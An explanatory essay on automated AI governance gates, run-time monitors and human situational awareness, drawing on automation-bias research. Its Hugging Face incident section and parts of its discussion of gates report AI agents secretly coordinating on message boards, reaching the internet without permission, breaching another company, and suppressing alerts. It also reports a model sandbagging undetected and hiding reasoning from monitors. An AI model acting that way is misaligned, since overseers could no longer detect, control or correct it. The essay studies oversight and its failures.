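# Automated AI governance checks and human understanding of deployed AI risk

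## Automated gates and what they check

An automated gate is a software check that allows or blocks an AI system, a new version of a model or a single action according to a set criterion. Companies that build or use AI place gates before a model goes into service, when someone changes it, and while it runs. The gates, together with the records and approvals around them, make up a governance pipeline. The pipeline usually includes an overseer, a person who is responsible for judging the system's risk and can stop or change it. Gates appeal to companies because models change often and can act thousands of times a day, faster than people can check by hand.

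Automated gates spare overseers from checking a deployed AI system themselves. An overseer who used to read test results and customer complaints may now see a row of green ticks, and may have a poorer idea of what could go wrong. But gates also produce measurements that nobody had before, and they free time for the cases that need thought. It is an open question whether gates leave the people responsible for a system knowing less about its risks than they otherwise would, and if so, under what conditions.

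### An update at an insurer

An imaginary insurer has a claims assistant that uses a language model to read customers' claims, answer their questions and recommend whether to pay. The company wants to replace the model with a newer version, and the update has to get through five steps.

The first check is for documentation. Software searches the company's model register for the records that the compliance department requires: a statement of intended use, a description of the training data, a test report and the name of an owner. It checks that each record exists and has a recent date, and an update can pass without anyone opening the files. The overseer, here the head of claims, sees four green ticks. A missing record stops the update unless the compliance department grants a waiver, which lets the update go ahead and gives the team thirty days to write the document.

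The new model then processes 2,000 old claims for which experienced adjusters have already agreed on the right answer. The data science team set the pass mark at 95 per cent after talking to the claims department. The model matches the adjusters on 1,924 claims, or 96.2 per cent. The head of claims receives only the percentage and the word "pass", but she can open a log containing the 76 wrong answers. If the score had fallen just short, a small committee could still have accepted the update, with a written reason.

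On the same claims, a bias test compares how often the model recommends payment to customers over 65 and to younger customers. The legal department chose the groups and the limit, a gap of three percentage points. The rates are 79 and 81 per cent, so the update passes, and the head of claims sees a gap of two points. Some other groups in the data are too small to compare. For those, the software prints "insufficient data" and lets the update through by default.

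In the fourth step, the head of claims receives a one-page summary of the results so far, with buttons to approve or reject the update. Company policy specifies who must sign and how soon, but not what she must examine, so she uses her own judgement. Where the law requires human oversight, a company would cite this step as one example of it. If she rejects the update, it goes back to the data scientists. If she does not answer within five days, the request goes to her deputy.

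Once the update is live, a run-time monitor takes over. Before each reply reaches the customer, a second, smaller model scores it between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that it breaks a rule, for example by promising money that the policy does not cover. The operations team set the limit at 0.8 on the advice of the monitor's vendor. Replies above the limit wait in a queue for a human adjuster, who releases or rewrites them, and the head of claims gets a weekly count.

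### Hits, misses and false alarms

The monitor scores a hit when it stops a reply that breaks a rule, a miss when it lets such a reply through, and a false alarm when it stops a harmless one. Suppose the assistant writes 5,000 replies in a week, 50 of which break a rule, and the monitor stops 140. If 40 of the 140 are real violations, the monitor has 40 hits, 100 false alarms and 10 misses. Whoever sets the limit has to trade misses against false alarms. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, might reduce the misses to four but add several hundred more harmless replies to the queue.

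False alarms are easier to see than misses because every false alarm goes to an adjuster. A miss does not appear in the queue or the weekly count, so the company learns of it from a complaint, a lawsuit or a deliberate search through the replies that the monitor passed.

Developers openly warn customers about false alarms. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, tells users that the company's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. When this happens, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get a request to review the action before the task continues, while tasks sent through OpenAI's API stop.

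### Three kinds of gate

The insurer's first four steps run on compliance software, which companies that use AI buy or build to check that they meet their own obligations. Its run-time monitor is a classifier, a program that labels each output or action as allowed or not. Before the insurer received the new model, the model's developer used capability and safety thresholds to help decide whether to release it.

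One current example of compliance software comes from privacy law, not AI governance. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) describes a tool sold by the company DataGrail that ranks a business's privacy risks and drafts a privacy impact assessment, a document on how a product uses personal data and what could go wrong. A person then approves the draft. With older tools, employees wrote the rules by hand and worked out the risks themselves from information the software provided. DataGrail's chief executive, Daniel Barber, said that AI lets people do ten times as much work, but that legal decisions still need human oversight. Meta cited a shift to AI in October 2025 when it cut members of a compliance team, part of an organisation that helps it uphold a $5 billion privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. It declined to say how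 many people it had laid off or how many remained.

AI developers instead have to decide whether a model has become capable of something so dangerous that it needs extra protection. They define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies that published frameworks for managing such risks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and noted that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold the companies to account. A high score on a test for a dangerous capability closes the gate, at least until the safeguards are in place, whereas a high score on the insurer's test opened it.

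OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

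Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. That was enough for it to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, even though it had not shown that the model was that capable. In further tests, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model builds attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran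 commands on the host computer. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and released it on 3 September with stronger safeguards.

Only part of that sequence was automatic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on how the company meets its legal duties, explains that its scalable tests measure proxies for the dangerous ability against performance levels that OpenAI fixes beforehand. The decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board provides oversight. The thresholds can also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023.

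Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" that a model reaches before the critical level. Reaching it triggers a closer assessment, with outside experts where needed. If Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, its response may include moving the alert threshold. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis."

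Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds, but the company writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. In February 2026, Anthropic had already noted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). At all three developers, the automated tests serve mainly to trigger human review.

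Classifiers for single actions leave much less room for that. Codex writes and runs programs inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the user's computer, and must request approval for anything outside it. Originally a person decided on each request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that instead sends the request to a second AI agent, which decides whether the action should run and gives a rationale. After a refusal, Codex must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones if the user has given enough authority for them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a comparable auto mode.

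OpenAI gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions as an example. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer handled the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask a person three times. With manual approval, a person would have faced all 720 requests. OpenAI says the reviewer generally reduces the requests that reach a person by roughly 200 times, "while still catching many of the actions humans would want stopped." OpenAI does not quantify "many", and the snapshot does not count the approved actions that a careful person would have refused. The 99 per cent approval rate does not show whether there were many such actions, since nearly all the requests may have been harmless.

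### What is left for people to do

In Codex's manual mode, a person must approve each request to cross the sandbox boundary. The full request appears on screen, but the person can click to approve it without reading it.

Someone who monitors and intervenes lets the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. OpenAI's newest monitoring supports this kind of work. It samples every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This requires about 20 per cent more computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The people who respond to alerts see the cases the monitor flags and may see few others.

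Reviewing totals is more distant still, because the reviewer sees only counts unless she looks up individual cases. The insurer uses all three arrangements. The head of claims approves the update, her adjusters intervene in individual replies, and she then follows the assistant through a weekly number.

Such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much the monitor missed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what its operators intend) as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better behaviour, and its other alignment tests point the same way. But the company also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many monitors rely on.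 A count of flags can fall because the model misbehaves less or because the monitor catches a smaller share of its misbehaviour, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

### What a pass means

A pass shows that the measured property met its threshold when the test ran. An overseer who concludes from this that the risk is acceptable must also assume that the test resembles real use and that the score tracks the harm she cares about. Either assumption can be false even when the system passes every check.

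Suppose that 40 of the insurer's 2,000 test claims concerned floods, and that 30 of the new model's 76 wrong answers were refusals of flood claims it should have paid. The update would still have passed with 96.2 per cent, because the model did well on the other 1,960 claims. The documentation check confirmed only that the test report was in place. The bias test compared age groups, not types of damage, and the monitor checks for promises of money that the policy does not cover, not for valid claims that the assistant turns down. The flood problem is a silent defect, a fault that passes every automated check and that only a person's own inquiry reveals. The head of claims could find it in ten minutes by opening the log, but otherwise she will probably learn of it after the next flood.

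OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

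A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities may understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound because better tools and techniques may later draw out more. The model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, although the company has mostly seen such evasion when it instructed the model to try.

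A gate also provides no information about a system that never goes through it. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reported.

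## Situational awareness of deployed AI

Whether automated gates leave an overseer knowing less depends on what counts as knowing. The insurer's head of claims knows that the new model scored 96.2 per cent, but not that it refuses most flood claims. Researchers who study pilots and power plant operators would say that she lacks situational awareness. This consists of perceiving what a system is doing, understanding what that means and anticipating what may follow. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the best-known account of the idea in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995).

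### Perception, comprehension and projection

Endsley distinguishes three levels of situational awareness, each building on the one before. The first, perception, means noticing the relevant facts. Someone who oversees a deployed AI system needs to know which version is running, what data and tools it can reach, what people use it for, and whether errors and complaints are rising. At the insurer, perception would mean seeing that the model wrongly refused 30 of the 40 flood claims in the test.

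Comprehension means relating those facts to each other and to the overseer's goals. The head of claims would have to recognise that the 30 refusals come from a single fault, that the policies cover these customers, and that the overall score hid the problem. This takes as much knowledge of insurance as of AI.

Projection means anticipating what the system will do next. A model that refuses flood claims does little harm in a dry summer, but it will do a great deal in a wet autumn, when hundreds of claims may arrive in a week and the monitor will not block the refusals. A language model's behaviour is often harder to project than an aircraft's because it can change with a new version, a reworded instruction or an unfamiliar kind of customer.

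A person can perceive a fact without understanding it. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg among accidents involving automation. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they could see the digits they had dialled in but misunderstood what they meant, because they were wrong about which mode the autopilot was in.

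How much an overseer needs to know depends on her job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides AI oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers follow performance over longer periods and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. At the insurer, these are roughly the adjusters, the head of claims with her data scientists, and the compliance department. An adjuster can understand every reply in her queue and still not know that the assistant is turning down valid flood claims.

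### Records, transparency and explanations

Situational awareness is a state of a person at a particular time. Companies provide documentation, transparency and explainability in its name, but these are different things. Documentation is a set of records, transparency means that people can get information about the system, and explainability means that they can get reasons for its outputs in a form they can follow. All three can help an overseer become aware of a problem, but the insurer could have all three while nobody there knew about the floods.

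The log of 76 wrong answers is complete, accurate and open to the head of claims, but it does not make the company aware of the fault until someone reads it and works out what the errors have in common. Even if the software attached an explanation to each refusal, such as "water damage, exclusion 4b", each one would look reasonable alone. Awareness can also exist without records. An adjuster who has dealt with angry customers after a flood may suspect the fault before anyone records it.

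Gaube and colleagues treat transparency and explainability as possible prerequisites for effective oversight. They also point out that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the power to take it. Awareness provides that understanding, but an overseer who sees a risk and cannot stop the system is still unable to reduce it.

### How researchers measure awareness

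Endsley developed her method of measuring situational awareness for flight simulators. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning at a random moment, blanks the screens and questions the operator about the situation. The questions come from an analysis of what the job requires and cover all three levels of awareness. The experimenter then compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

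This comparison matters because operators who have missed a fact do not know they have missed it, so questionnaires in which they rate their own awareness may measure little more than confidence. The pausing method partly tests memory, which is a weakness because an operator who knows where to look up a number has less need to remember it.

For an overseer whose decisions take hours or days, there is no simulation to freeze, but a colleague can ask her to close the dashboard. The head of claims might face these five questions, with the correct answers in brackets:

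1. Of the replies that the monitor stopped last week, how many really broke a rule? (40 of 140.)
2. On which type of claim did the new model do worst in the test? (Floods, where it wrongly refused 30 of 40.)
3. The bias test printed "insufficient data" for some groups and let the update through. What did the test establish about how the assistant treats them? (Nothing.)
4. This week the monitor stopped 70 replies, half as many as last week, although the assistant wrote just as many. Has the assistant improved? (The count cannot settle it. Someone would have to check a sample of the replies that the monitor passed.)
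5. If a flood brings in 400 claims next month, roughly how many will the assistant wrongly refuse? (About 300, if the claims resemble those in the test. Since the test had only 40 flood claims, anything from 240 to 340 is a reasonable answer.)

The first two questions test perception, the next two test comprehension, and the last tests projection. An overseer who relied only on the test score, the word "pass" and the weekly count would fail the quiz, because they contain none of the answers.

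### Does automation lower awareness?

The main worry is that an operator who hands a task to a machine may follow the task less closely, and then struggle to take over when the machine fails. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a car navigation task to test how automation affects situational awareness. Participants made decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The five conditions ranged from no help to full automation. In the three between, the participant chose from the system's suggestions, approved its decision or could veto it. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Those with low awareness took longer to decide. Participants who had used automation perceived the facts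 about as well as those who had worked by hand, but comprehended them less well.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that operators most likely lost situational awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing of information. A person watching a machine choose can take in information without working out what it means, which they would have to do if they were choosing themselves. Keeping the operator partly in control reduced the loss. If this finding carries over to AI governance, giving the head of claims more figures would not help much unless she had decisions to make with them.

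The effect depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a later experiment in which thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. When the machine carried out the actions, participants performed better in normal operation but recovered less well after a failure. When the machine selected among the options, they had lower workload and higher situational awareness. The lower workload may have left them more attention for the situation as a whole. Companies hope for this benefit when they introduce gates, and the experiment shows that it is possible.

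Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) meta-analysed 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ordered the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine did and how far it went from gathering information towards acting on it. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situational awareness also fell, and performance was worse when the automation failed. These declines were most likely when the machine went from analysing information to selecting the action.

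Automated gates cross the line from analysing information to selecting an action. Software that shows the head of claims how often the model refuses each type of claim is only analysing information, but if it turns those figures into a "pass" and lets the update through, it has selected the action. The results of these experiments may not carry over to AI oversight, however, because the participants mostly worked on simulated laboratory tasks in which the situation changed by the minute. An overseer of AI can wait a day before opening a log, and may have worked in the business for twenty years.

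Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the laboratory results apply to experienced professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they studied licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. They did not find the predicted trade-off, in which more automation improves routine performance but lowers operators' awareness and makes them worse at handling failures. Real operators work in crews, follow procedures and know their plant, any of which might keep them aware of what the automation is doing.

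Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the trade-off, which concerns what happens when the automation fails. The dispute does not overturn the laboratory finding, but it makes it risky to assume that the finding holds everywhere. It is unclear which group AI overseers resemble. They are professionals, like the nuclear operators, but few of them rehearse failures in a simulator, and the system they oversee may change every few weeks.

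### Whether the term explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who research industrial and aviation safety, argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms such as situational awareness and complacency label a failure without explaining it. If an investigator writes that a crew flew into a mountain because they lost situational awareness, the evidence for this is the crash itself. No observation could disprove such an explanation, because anything the crew overlooked counts in its favour. A better explanation would break the failure into parts that an investigator can check, such as what the display showed and what else the crew were doing at the time.

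Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended the concept of situation awareness in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They argued mainly that awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can measure it separately, by comparing what a person believes with the true state of the world. A pilot can understand the situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and succeed by luck. The paper also cited many experiments in which measures of awareness helped predict performance.

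Both sides are right about different uses of the term. If the head of claims scores one out of five on the quiz in March, a colleague can predict that an autumn flood will catch her unprepared, and could be wrong. But if nobody quizzes her before November, and the company then announces that she lacked awareness, it has only repeated that she did not see the problem coming. Accident reports nearly always use the term in the second way, because nobody stopped the work to ask questions beforehand.

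### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has published enough about its July 2026 incident to try the concept on a real case. Its models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests of their hacking ability. Customers were not using the models, but OpenAI's staff were responsible for them and could have stopped the tests. Nobody measured what those staff understood at the time, so the three levels can help sort the known facts but not prove causation.

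According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent in late May using an improvised message board, where agents that should have worked separately were leaving each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The team perceived these signs, but OpenAI does not explain whether the team failed to see why they mattered, or saw why and had no clear way to report them. OpenAI does admit to weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs.

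The next chance came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using the message board to move through the network. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. They did not recognise how serious the activity was or where it would lead. Hacking may have looked normal in a test that asks models to hack. OpenAI notes in its technical report that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which would make it hard for even an attentive responder to understand what was happening.

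The leaders who handled the response on 5 July had a different gap in their knowledge. After an outage, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken over a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and reported one of them to the supplier. It resumed the tests on 7 July. But the leaders did not know about the message board or see why it mattered that agents were communicating with each other, although colleagues had seen the board in May and again eight days before. They appear to have understood the evidence they had, which showed a security flaw that needed fixing. Knowing that agents shared discoveries would have changed what that evidence meant, because an agent that finds a way round a repair can tell the others. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

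In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, a security expert at the advisory firm, blames the security team for failing to anticipate further attempts. He argues that the team knew which service the agents were exploiting and should have added monitoring to detect new attempts and whatever followed them. He calls the omission "nothing short of negligence". His criticism does not depend on whether the leaders knew about the message board. By 5 July, responders had found enough to foresee that an agent that had broken into a service once might well try again.

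The worst of the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI's staff did not notice it, so they lacked even the perception that situational awareness requires. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own models only on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its systems. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

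OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the written reasoning of models in many of its main training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in early July might not have done as well, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation with the benefit of hindsight.

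An earlier alert would also have helped only if the person who received it had reacted differently from the on-call staff of 27 June, who received an alert and looked into it. OpenAI has since changed its rules on when responders must pause a test, which addresses a part of the problem that more monitoring cannot solve.

None of Endsley's levels failed throughout the company. The team in May had seen the message board, the responders in June had connected it to the test, and the leaders in July had the authority to keep the tests closed, but nobody in OpenAI's account had all three. The levels describe one person's awareness, so they fit this case awkwardly. In 2006, Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed treating awareness as spread across a whole system of people and tools. On this view, information failed to pass between people who each knew something useful.

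Dekker and Hollnagel's objection has some force here, because saying that the leaders lacked awareness of the message board adds nothing to OpenAI's statement that they did not know about it. They did not know because OpenAI had not extended its monitors to these tests, its staff had no clear rule on when to escalate, and the behaviour did not fit the company's categories. But the levels are useful for judging the remedies. Wider monitoring improves perception and better categories improve comprehension, but neither ensures that a warning reaches the person who can stop the test.

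The incident also gives only weak support to the idea that automation makes the people in charge less alert. Software raised the alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Only the May warning is recorded as something people observed, with no mention of an alert by OpenAI, and it had the least effect of the four. With more automation, the company might have known more, and sooner. But automated monitoring has limits. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, noted in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had reported in October that agents in internal use were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An overseer who relied only on the monitor would not notice such a change.

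How much OpenAI's staff should have foreseen is now a legal question. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the lawsuit Bonta filed on 16 November calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI's own wording differs slightly between two documents published the same day. It concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but writes "should have" in the blog post.

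Other people at OpenAI may have known more. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that, before the attack, the company knew about other message boards that agents had set up on public websites while doing harmless search tasks. Its evidence includes visits from OpenAI's internet addresses to one of these sites just before the activity there stopped. The visits suggest that someone at the company had noticed the activity, but they don't show who it was or whether the leaders of the July response had heard about it.

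Outside investigators could not establish which OpenAI employees knew what, and when, so the public record on this comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company invited three researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days on its premises and concentrated on what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) excludes OpenAI's own investigation process from its scope. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, criticise the arrangement because the company that built the model also chose the investigators and decided what they could see.

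## Automation complacency and automation bias

The insurer's head of claims could have found the flood problem by reading a log she had access to. Psychologists who study automation have two explanations for why a competent person might not read such a log, or might learn of the fault and approve the update anyway. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk warrants because it usually works. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation over other available evidence, including one's own judgment.

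Suppose the head of claims opened the log for each of the last six updates and found only scattered mistakes. When the seventh arrives, she sees the green ticks and approves it without opening the log. She has become complacent, because she is relying on six good results instead of checking the new one. Suppose instead that an adjuster tries the new model on a few old claims and emails her that it refused three flood victims he would have paid. She reads the email, sees "pass" on the summary page, and decides that a test on 2,000 claims must be a better guide than one adjuster. This is automation bias, because she had read contrary evidence and still went with the software.

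Researchers divide automation bias errors into omission errors, where a person fails to act on a problem that the machine did not flag, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite having better information available. Omission errors are hard to distinguish from complacency, because in both cases the person has stopped looking. An automated gate that passes a system with an undetected defect makes both kinds of error more likely, because the overseer gets no warning and the "pass" amounts to a recommendation to approve.

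### Experiments in flight simulators

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to detect any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

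After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so people may relax around any system that behaves the same way for long enough, even an unreliable one. But when participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. In this experiment, therefore, people became complacent only when they had other work to do. The head of claims also has other work, since she runs a department and approving model updates is a small part of her week.

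In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied omission and commission errors. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task in which they kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

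The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map showed to be wrong. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent). Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

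The students did this even though they underrated the aid. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) likens working with such an aid to working in a group, where people tend to put in less effort than they would alone. If the comparison holds, an overseer may know that a gate is imperfect and still leave the checking to it.

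The published paper's abstract emphasises that people without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true of the events that the aid got wrong, but over the whole task the students with the aid did better, as Skitka's averages show:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
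| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students gained about eleven correct responses by using the aid and lost about six. Whether they were better off overall depends on how serious the twelve failures would have been in real life. They were if every event matters equally, but not if one of the twelve was an engine fire.

### Practice, training and expertise

These experiments tested students rather than professionals. However, the main synthesis of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that experience offers little protection. It found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

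Aviation Today describes an experiment in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire to airline pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available, but virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

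In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they had to. A third group also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

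Only the explanation made students less likely to follow wrong instructions. Those who received it followed 2.59 of six on average, against 3.84 in the group told only that they could verify. Ordering people to verify, showing a reminder on the screen and having a second person present made no reliable difference. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. An explanation may help people doubt an instruction they see, but omission errors occur when the aid gives no instruction.

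These results fit the conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, since even the best-informed group followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. A reduction of a third is still useful. The result for pairs is more troubling for companies, which often respond to risk by requiring a second signature. Skitka's co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while they watched the instruments, but a busy deputy at an insurer has much the same demands on their attention.

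### Silent defects in code written by AI

The closest recent evidence on AI comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people oversee a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. They first interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they had noticed their inattention only after something went wrong.

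Interviews cannot show how often this happens, so the researchers ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks in which the agent wrote a function. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that caused the automated checks to fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code.

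Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent; one of the 72 planned attempts produced no usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so a manager who asked them whether the code was right would have learned very little.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than trust the checks, such as running the code again or asking the agent to look it over. But much of this checking could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and refunds, and its code ignored the refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example that came with the task would not have shown this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

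Participants tested a risk relevant to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five cases they had the evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant. In another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. An audit trail of these sessions would show a lot of human review, but it would take a programmer to tell which of it was useful.

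More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not help. Nine of twelve participants resolved the refund defect, but only one of twelve resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, so the overall average of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

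Halfway through the experiment, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants resolved then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks, but the result suggests that overseers can improve if they find out what they missed, which practice with a gate alone would not reveal.

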